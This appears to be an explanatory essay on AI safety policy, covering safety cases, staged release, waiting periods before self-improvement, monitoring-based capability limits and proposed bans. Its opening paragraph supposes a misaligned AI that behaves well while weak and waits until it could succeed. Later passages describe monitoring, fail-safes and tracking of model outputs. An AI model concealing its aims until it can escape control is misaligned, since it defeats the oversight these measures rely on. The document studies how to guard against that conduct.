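Yudkowsky's argument raises another problem for the climbing analogy. A misaligned AI that knew it was weak might behave well until it could succeed, in which case withholding safety measures would not produce a small early accident. Once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, further increases in its strength may add little to the possible damage. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if damage has a maximum, their argument applies only below the height at which a fall might be fatal, although they also mention fates worse than extinction.

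The paper is more persuasive about a narrower class of measures, those that hide small failures without removing their causes. If a company trains a model to stop showing a fault but the underlying fault remains, the company loses a warning and may go on to build a stronger system. Measures that limit the damage from a failure are harder to fit into the argument. Cappelen and colleagues agree that handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber go higher but also let her slow her fall, could be a great idea.

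### Smaller and reversible steps

The participant from the AI Futures Project described two ways to make a first critical try less dangerous. Developers can test the system in conditions very similar to its real use, so that deployment is less of a first try. They can also add layers of protection, monitoring, and incentives for the AI to cooperate, so that a failure would not be catastrophic.

Taking smaller steps helps with the first of these, but how much depends on how risk varies with the size of a step. Suppose one large jump in capability has a 20 percent risk of irreversible failure, and a company divides it into ten equal steps. If risk is proportional to the size of a step, each step carries a 2 percent risk and the total is about 18 percent, only slightly lower. If risk grows with the square of the size, each step carries 0.2 percent and the total is about 2 percent. The second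 case is plausible if experience with one system is a much better guide to a slightly stronger system than to a far stronger one. But smaller steps reduce risk this way only if developers learn from each step before taking the next.

One way to make them stop is to require a safety case before each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says companies should need structured safety documentation to continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for its results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and explains that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The transfer problem applies here too, since a safety case for a new model has to rely largely on evidence from older ones.

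The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, also reports that several senior managers would review each safety case and that any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected training would pause automatically as a fail-safe default. Companies would also track where a model's outputs had gone, for example into training data for other models or into grading their work, so that they could remove the model's influence if it turned out to be misaligned. Without such records, deleting the model would not undo what its successors had learned from it.

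By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before public release. According to the same OpenAI post, the company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. Staged release helps because a company can withdraw a model from its own staff more easily than from millions of customers. It helps less if the danger comes from using the model inside the company, such as to build its successor.

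*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. It also proposes risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, and safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

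Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait far too short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that rapid self-improvement would take six more generations of Anthropic's models to reach its most dangerous stage. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six of the recommended waits would total 12 to 18 months.

The wait could also delay a company less than it appears, since staff can keep building the next model with the previous one's help. The Straits Times reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that had cut the time between generations from six months to three, a 14-day wait would add back at most about 15 percent of the three months removed, whereas a 90-day wait would add back nearly all of it.

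Time helps with some problems. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said this helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But a waiting period reveals only failures that appear before it ends, and Mars Observer's fault took eleven months to develop. Waiting also can't reveal what happens when the model starts building its successor, because the model isn't allowed to do that during the wait. It does give the company a chance to see how the model behaves in other uses and decide against letting it build a successor.

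OpenAI made a different proposal on 30 November, the day Amodei published his. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, and that developers could raise these limits as safeguards improved. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests.

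A common measure would help regulators define a small step, but a small gain in predicting text might hide a large gain in some particular ability. Monitoring results also have to reach the people who can act on them. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay reported that two Soviet specialists had calculated that a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode in the way one later did. The manuals forbade operators from getting near the conditions for such an explosion, but the control room did not display the key number, which a computer in another building had to calculate.

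Some critics would rather not take the most dangerous steps at all. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a member of Congress who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that good engineers succeed at hard projects partly by refusing hopeless ones, and that such engineers would not try to build a superintelligence with current methods.

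Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. People could end an unnecessary pause, but they might not be able to reverse a lead that a rival gained during it. OpenAI sees common standards as a partial answer, because they would let developers be cautious without falling behind competitors.

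Any of these measures could still fail if the people in charge ignored the results. The AI Futures Project has run several war games about this period in which AIs slightly better than humans told company leaders that they could not reliably align the next generation of AIs and needed to slow down. The leaders overruled them because competitors would not wait.
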